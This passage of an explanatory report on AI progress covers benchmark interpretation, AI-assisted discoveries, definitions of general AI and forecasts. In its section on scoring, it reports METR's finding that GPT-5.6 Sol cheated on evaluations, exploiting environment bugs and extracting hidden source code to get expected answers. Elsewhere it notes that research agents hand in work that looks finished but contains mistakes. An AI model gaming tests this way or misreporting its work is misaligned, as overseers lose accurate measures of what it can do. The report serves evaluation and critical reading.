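Anthropic gives more detail about particular experiments. One examined whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

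To test models' judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because the company had picked moments when the researchers were mistaken. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, the copy of Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

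### Which layers are still human?

People still supply almost all of the training text and choose almost all of the goals. DeepSeek dropped worked solutions from one stage of training, but its model had already been trained on trillions of words written by people. In mid-2026, Anthropic said that large gaps remained between Claude and people in deciding which problems are worth working on and which results to trust, though it expected the gaps to narrow.

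People and models now both supply the layers in between. Models judge answers, rewrite examples, write tools and run experiments, but people usually choose the problem and design the test of success. People are hardest to replace where no program can check the work, which is why DeepSeek went back to human annotators for writing.

These layers don't matter equally to how far off general AI is. People wrote the text once, and developers can reuse it for every new model, but questions and graders for each new field take more human work. A system that needs this for every occupation will spread slowly, however good it becomes at each one. Astra's result with the Adapter is interesting because Astra got through 55 games it hadn't seen without anyone preparing it for each one, though all of them had the same controls and the same kind of screen.

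## How should a headline result be read?

Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with scores that earlier models got using a different harness. Headlines often leave out details like this. Six questions are usually enough to find what is missing, whether the result is a match, a test score or a scientific discovery.

### What was it compared with?

A program may win because it is better or because its opponent had a handicap. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and had won 28, drawn 72 and lost none. ChessBase (2017), a chess news site, admired AlphaZero but called the comparison misleading, for several reasons:

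- Both programs had exactly one minute per move. Tore Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that his team had worked hard on making it spend extra time at critical points, which is useless under a fixed limit.
- Stockfish had no opening book (a store of good first moves) and no endgame tablebases (which give perfect play when few pieces are left). It was also an older version.
- AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which nobody could buy, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors in an unusual configuration.
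- DeepMind published only ten of the games, all of them wins for AlphaZero.

AlphaZero also did worse when DeepMind chose the openings. Playing Black in one line of the Sicilian Defence, it won three games, lost seven and drew 40.

A year later, DeepMind published a paper in *Science* that addressed most of the objections with a 1,000-game match. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish also had its tablebases. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. In further matches it beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which partly answers the complaint about hardware.

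If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, a lead of about 100 Elo points. (ChessBase's estimate of 130 is too high.) In the second match it scored 57.45%, a lead of about 52 points. Some of that drop may come from the longer games, since chess programs draw more often when they have more time. Still, the critics were probably right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, although the lead did not disappear under fair conditions.

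Even a fair match only tests a program against the opponents it plays. KataGo beats professionals, but it has lost to an amateur who had learned its weakness.

### What did people contribute?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In viruses that infect bacteria, Claude found the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

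People chose the type of enzyme and told Claude to search public databases for interesting examples that nobody had described. About 950 Claude agents then examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). One agent noticed the repeats, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists reviewed its report and did all the laboratory experiments (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*).

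Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. He objected that his group had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which carried the New York Times' report. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished one. He had put drafts of his dissertation into a private Claude account.

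Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he can't show that it did. He sees two possible explanations: information about his research reached the model in training, or the search depended on more human knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible. Anthropic denies that it trained the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

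The best evidence for Anthropic's account comes from its records of the search. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that these records show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. That would be hard to explain if a person had pointed out the repeats. But the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper, and the records can't show everything the model learned in training.

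Humans also contributed more than the short instruction suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background know which enzymes are worth searching for and can tell which of 20 reports deserves an experiment.

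"Autonomous" therefore fairly describes the 21-hour search, if Anthropic's records are accurate, but not the whole project. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's "without guidance" was true only of each training run. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, and the finding is still at an early stage because nobody yet knows what the system does.

### How was success scored?

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

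| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the highest is nearly seven working weeks. A reporter could have used the same test to write that OpenAI had fallen behind or that it was far ahead of everyone.

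Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and METR had few of these to begin with. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. This shortage of long tasks helps explain why the middle estimate has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

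METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The right way to score cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who needs working software should count it as failure, because code that passes the tests without working is useless. Someone worried about security might be more interested in how often the model found a way to cheat.

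### Is the test sound?

A benchmark can have wrong answers in its answer key, or a model may have seen the questions before. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark of AI programming, had both problems. The model has to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software, and a program then tests the repaired code.

In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. This can happen if a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention.

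The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models found them difficult. That is 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. There may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This raises scores, while faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that rejects every other correct repair. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memorization more than programming ability.

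OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI sells programming models, so it has an interest in which tests people trust, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Replacements need the same scrutiny, and OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test, in 2026.

### Is it new?

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, tracks them on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He deleted his post after Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom himself didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed.

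Finding those papers was still useful, since a solution may be decades old and use different terms from the question. But it is evidence that a model can search the literature, not that it can do original mathematics. The mistake came from treating one person's list as a record of everything mathematicians know. Any claim to be first can have the same problem. In the enzyme dispute, the earlier work was unpublished, so no search of the literature would have found it.

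It would also have been a mistake to conclude from this episode that models couldn't solve open problems. By August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) could mention in passing that several Erdős problems were being solved each month. That is a company's comment, not a measurement. Announcements also tend to leave out the problems a model failed to solve, so they can't be used to work out a success rate. Controlled runs, such as Epoch AI's on Erdős problems in September 2026, are a better way to find one.

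### Is it ahead of the trend?

A result can be impressive without arriving any earlier than people should have expected. When the first AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, some people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had thought this was at least a decade away. The day before the match with Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) compared AlphaGo with earlier programs and found it less surprising than that claim suggested.

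Nobody had surveyed experts properly, and those who gave a date disagreed. But in 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita simply extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best human players in four years. Brundage reckons he was only one year out. Progress slowed for a while after 2011, but it had picked up again before DeepMind announced its result. A program by one or two researchers at Facebook had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months by using neural networks.

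AlphaGo also had far more computing power than its rivals. Its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs. Brundage could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 processors, except Facebook's, which used up to 64 GPUs. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, plots results against human players and lists the variation in hardware as one of the weaknesses of its data. At one event in 2014, the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores.

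In DeepMind's own measurements, the same program had an Elo rating of about 2,200 on its smallest hardware and well over 3,000 on its largest, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Brundage thought the smallest version was only slightly better than the best earlier programs. That seems a little ungenerous, because Crazy Stone, one of those programs, was rated about 1,900, and a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of games. The new method therefore helped a good deal, but most of the jump that made headlines depended on hardware.

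Brundage wanted to adjust for data and effort too. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, and 15 to 20 people worked on it. He concluded that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend, but that it was unclear whether it was ahead at all after adjusting for what DeepMind had put in.

Adjusting for hardware makes sense for judging whether DeepMind had a better idea than its rivals, but not for predicting when a computer will beat the world champion, because a rich company can buy the hardware. Brundage also tried a forecast of this second kind. Assuming no improvement to the program, he extended the relationship between computing power and rating to the longer thinking time of the Lee Sedol match and got about 3,500. The version that won was rated 3,739.

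AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs in its matches against AlphaGo Lee, which used 48, so more hardware during play can't explain its lead.

### When the advance is real

Every result has some weakness, so a determined sceptic can use these questions to dismiss anything. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, is a good test of whether a sceptic is being reasonable. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the original 50. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

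The test changed between the two scores, but that can't explain the rise. Epoch AI's corrections in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which is a serious failure for the original test. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the best model of 2025 had solved every one of them and been marked wrong each time, its true score would have been only about 47%.

OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems and answers, which would be a good reason to doubt a score of 60%. It is a weaker reason to doubt 97.6%, because Epoch AI keeps some problems from OpenAI. A model that misses only one problem in 43 must have solved all of the withheld problems, or all but one.

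| Question | Does the Tier 4 result pass? |
|---|---|
| What was it compared with? | Yes. The earlier score is for a slightly different set, but the change is far too small to explain the rise. |
| What did people contribute? | Partly. OpenAI has published too little about Astra's training to show how much help experts gave. |
| How was success scored? | Yes. A program checks each answer, though not the reasoning behind it. |
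| Is the test sound? | Yes for the corrected set, no for the original. |
| Is it new? | Yes as a test of unfamiliar problems. It isn't new mathematics, because the authors already knew the answers. |
| Is it ahead of the trend? | The score can't settle this. |

Even a rise this large in 14 months can happen while ability grows at a steady rate. If the problems in a test are about equally hard, a model that is slightly too weak will fail nearly all of them, and one that is somewhat stronger will solve nearly all. To find out whether progress has sped up, researchers need a measure that covers a much wider range of difficulty and doesn't stop at 100%.

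## How close do current systems come to general AI?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. They have a good case under some published definitions of AGI, but not under others, including OpenAI's own.

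### Four definitions that researchers can test

The best-known scale comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It rates a system's performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and its generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard). As reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the scale says a narrow system does a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one does a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills.

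| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A general system has to meet the standard on most tasks, so AlphaGo Zero isn't on the scale for general systems, although it is at or near the top of the scale for narrow ones. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) reports that the systems of about 2024 reached only Level 1 as general AI. The leading models of late 2026 look closer to Level 2, because they beat nearly all skilled adults at competition mathematics but still fail at much ordinary office work.

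A more exact answer is hard to give because nobody has compared these models with skilled adults on a representative sample of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework that builds on the levels, says that existing tests "lack robust comparisons to human performance". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. A system counts as general whether it meets the standard on 60% of tasks or 99%.

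*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this using the tests that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, and each ability counts for 10% of the total score. Many of the questions are easy, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

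| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
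| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

AlphaGo Zero would score about 0%, because it can't read the questions. The latest model Hendrycks and colleagues scored was GPT-5. Astra would very probably do better, but a model that stores no long-term memories can't get above 90%, even with full marks elsewhere. A score of 90% would also make such a model seem close to general AI, even though it might forget every correction by the next day. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that strength in one area shouldn't make up for failure in another. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero.

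François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", accounting for what the system started with, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks are from the old. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less help and less practice is more intelligent. AlphaGo Zero is extremely skilled but inefficient, because it needed 4.9 million practice games to learn a single game, Go.

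Astra is harder to judge by this definition. With the Provider Adapter, it completed nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median person. But it had already trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. Astra is very inefficient if that training counts as experience, but it compares well if the training counts as part of what the system started with, as evolution does for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate problem that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

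OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AlphaGo Zero doesn't meet this definition because it outperforms people only at Go, which very few people are paid to play. Today's models don't meet it either if we count all paid work, because so much of that work is physical. If we count only work done at a computer, the answer depends on how much of it the models can finish without help.

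### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted evidence on this. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

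| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%, which makes little difference to a rise from minutes to days. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, though later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months.

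METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has hardly any tasks that long. When a model completes nearly every task in the set, the data can't show where its success rate would start to fall. Adding longer tasks would be expensive. For each month-long task, METR would have to pay skilled people to work on it for a month each, and it would need dozens of such tasks.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the standard rises. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, on an earlier set of tasks, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.58. If the curve kept the same shape, the horizon for 95% success would be about two minutes, though this is an extrapolation that a few faulty short tasks could distort.

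The 80% horizon is growing too. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that it was doubling every 4.2 months, or increasing about sevenfold a year. At that rate, a 27-minute horizon would reach just over three hours in a year. If the trend continues, low reliability may delay the use of these systems in many jobs by a year or two rather than rule it out.

### A broad index and a famous theorem

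Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, from easy to very hard, into one scale that doesn't stop at 100%. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and Astra 167 in September 2026. The last 17 points took 13 months, whereas the first 16 took 21. This is good evidence of rapid and broad improvement, but the index can't show how far current systems are from general AI because its scale has no mark for human ability.

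The most impressive single result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who found it by working with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their subject.

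Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also uses. Lean can check that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file, but not that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. Volunteers therefore used two independent programs to compare the theorem with the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers to test the proof. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the statement and the proof were both correct. Within a week, other Anthropic researchers and Claude had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

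People contributed a good deal to the claimed proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler branch of mathematics. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, so he substituted a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, some of which he says he doesn't yet fully understand. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that nobody else does either.

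No human had proved this before, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss the proof as copying. But formal mathematics, like Go, has exact rules and answers that can be checked with certainty, so the proof is weaker evidence about work that has neither.

### Office work and open-ended research

The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark tests office work more directly. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one task, the model has to claim expenses through an old company portal. This requires reading a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, looking up an employee number in an earlier report, reacting to an email that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about a discrepancy.

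The tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI, a model fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and its partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes.

| System | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

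*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in June, reports the Opus result, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026), published in August, reports the Qwen result. The other two are from Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of agents. It warns that Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so those changes may explain part of the rise from about 21% to 42%. OpenAI advertised 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but this is a partial score.

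Full completion is the better measure for an employer, who can't use an expenses claim with the wrong amount even if 96% of the work is correct. It is also very demanding. If checkpoints were independent, a model that passed 95% of them would finish only a quarter of the tasks. But in the benchmark's results, the models rarely failed at clicking buttons or writing code. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. These are serious weaknesses in an assistant that works alone.

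The gap remains on newer tests. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a benchmark, published on 27 November, that covers phones as well as computers. Its developers found that models were still well behind people on long tasks.

These results seem hard to reconcile with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The likely explanation is that the horizon depends on the type of task. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and an automatic check, whereas much of the difficulty in OSWorld 2.0 is working out what the task requires. A single horizon can't describe everything a model can do, just as a single Elo rating doesn't fully describe KataGo's strength.

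Research is even harder to specify. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two trials that used unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the models couldn't have read the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. Two trials are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question, but the pattern of competent engineering and poor judgement agrees with other evidence.

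OpenAI found something similar on a much larger scale. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for October, when agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research assignments without human intervention, up from 23% in March. They also finished 35% of those lasting four to eight hours, up from 13%. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI says the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and often hand in work that looks finished but contains mistakes.

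By OpenAI's own count, its agents needed help with over half of the AI research tasks that would take a person an afternoon, and AI research is the field its staff know best. That result falls well short of the charter's definition of general AI, though it is about twice as good as seven months earlier.

The newest models continue to improve. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and data analysis correctly in all five attempts. Repeating the questions is a useful way to measure reliability, though the figure is OpenAI's own. The model got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once, and an analyst with that record would need close supervision.

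### Is general AI already here?

The fullest argument that it is appeared before Astra existed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, answer yes. Their university's account, by Erika Johnson, sets out their reasoning:

1. General intelligence can't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind, because no single person has the first two and the third is just how one species happens to work.
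2. We credit other people with general intelligence on the evidence of what they can do, so we should judge machines in the same way.
3. The evidence comes in three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as an olympiad gold medal, and revolutionary discoveries. Few people ever reach the third.
4. Leading models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026. By the standard we apply to people, they therefore have general intelligence.

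The Riemann proof strengthens this case because it arguably belongs in the third tier. Chen and colleagues are also right that many critics hold models to a standard most people would fail.

An olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's general intelligence because human abilities tend to go together. A person who can win one can also learn to file an expenses claim, remember a correction and notice a new email. A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case, since it plays Go better than any human but can't play chess. A medal is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model than in a person, and we have to test the model's other abilities separately.

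*Turing cycles*, a reply to the commentary from February 2026, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so current systems have it in one sense and not in another. Chen and colleagues could reply that the same is true of people, and we still call them intelligent. But people differ much less from one another than they do from Claude.

Gary Marcus, who had disputed the claims about AlphaGo Zero, also disputed in September that Astra is AGI. His definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The best reply is that people are unreliable too. They misremember things and reason badly, and Chen and colleagues say that we don't deny their intelligence because of it. Marcus's position is stronger for now, at least on long tasks, because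 skilled people can finish the OSWorld 2.0 tasks and the models usually can't. He would have to give up that position if the 80% horizon kept growing at its recent rate and office tests showed the same improvement.

Other critics think models learn in the wrong way. Training stops before a company releases a model, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the network's weights. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that one of his main reasons for thinking general AI was still far off was that models don't remember what you tell them. A month earlier, Richard Sutton told Patel that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world that could provide feedback on whether they were right.

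Demis Hassabis raises this objection too, although he thinks general AI is near. In April 2026 he said that continual learning, memory and consistency were still missing, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

Both halves of the objection have reasonable answers. Developers now train models on the results of the models' own attempts as well as on human text, which weakens Sutton's claim that models only imitate. A harness can also save notes and summaries between sessions, and with this kind of help Astra learned unfamiliar games as it played. But a person can write down everything a teacher says about Go and still play badly, because skill comes from practice that changes the player. A few hours of note-taking in a simple game don't show that a model could get steadily better at a job over a year.

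Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people. In November 2025 he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, while a more talented student does well after 100 hours and has the better career. He also doubted that AGI was a useful target, since people start out without most skills and learn them on the job. Astra's results on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are the best evidence against his view, though Astra may have been trained on similar games.

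NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports Yann LeCun's reply to Elon Musk, who had greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun said that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of data and still no car that can drive itself everywhere. Someone answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is fair, but 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion is 10,000 times that. Another person pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. They do, but only in the areas and conditions their operators allow.

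LeCun added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. The state of household robots supports him, but whether this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skill, while METR cites a 1997 definition under which AGI must be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Chen and colleagues point out that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. But Hawking still understood the physical world, and LeCun thinks language models lack that understanding.

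The ARC Prize Foundation did not side with Huang and Brockman, although Astra had nearly completed the foundation's hardest test, because the games in it have fixed rules and definite endings. In December 2024, when an earlier OpenAI model did well on the foundation's original puzzles, Chollet said that general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, each new test is part of the search for such tasks, which answers the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a model does well. The expenses claim in OSWorld 2.0 shows that such tasks still exist.

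## When do forecasters expect general AI, and how well have they done?

Recent forecasts for general AI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2098. Part of that range comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but a surprising amount comes from forecasters predicting different events.

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It published the latest in September 2026, based on answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and it analysed 1,580 replies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Metaculus, a website where anyone can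 enter a forecast, has one question about a "weakly general" AI system and another about a "general" one.

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI research will reach successive stages of automation. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when the first stage, an automated coder, will arrive. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave an estimate for a later stage, a superhuman AI researcher.

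| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
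| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | September 2027 or August 2028 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | General AI | None | November 2030 or October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | None stated | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

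Each Metaculus question has two dates because forecasters can change their predictions at any time, and two snapshots from 2026 differ by one to two years.

### Which event?

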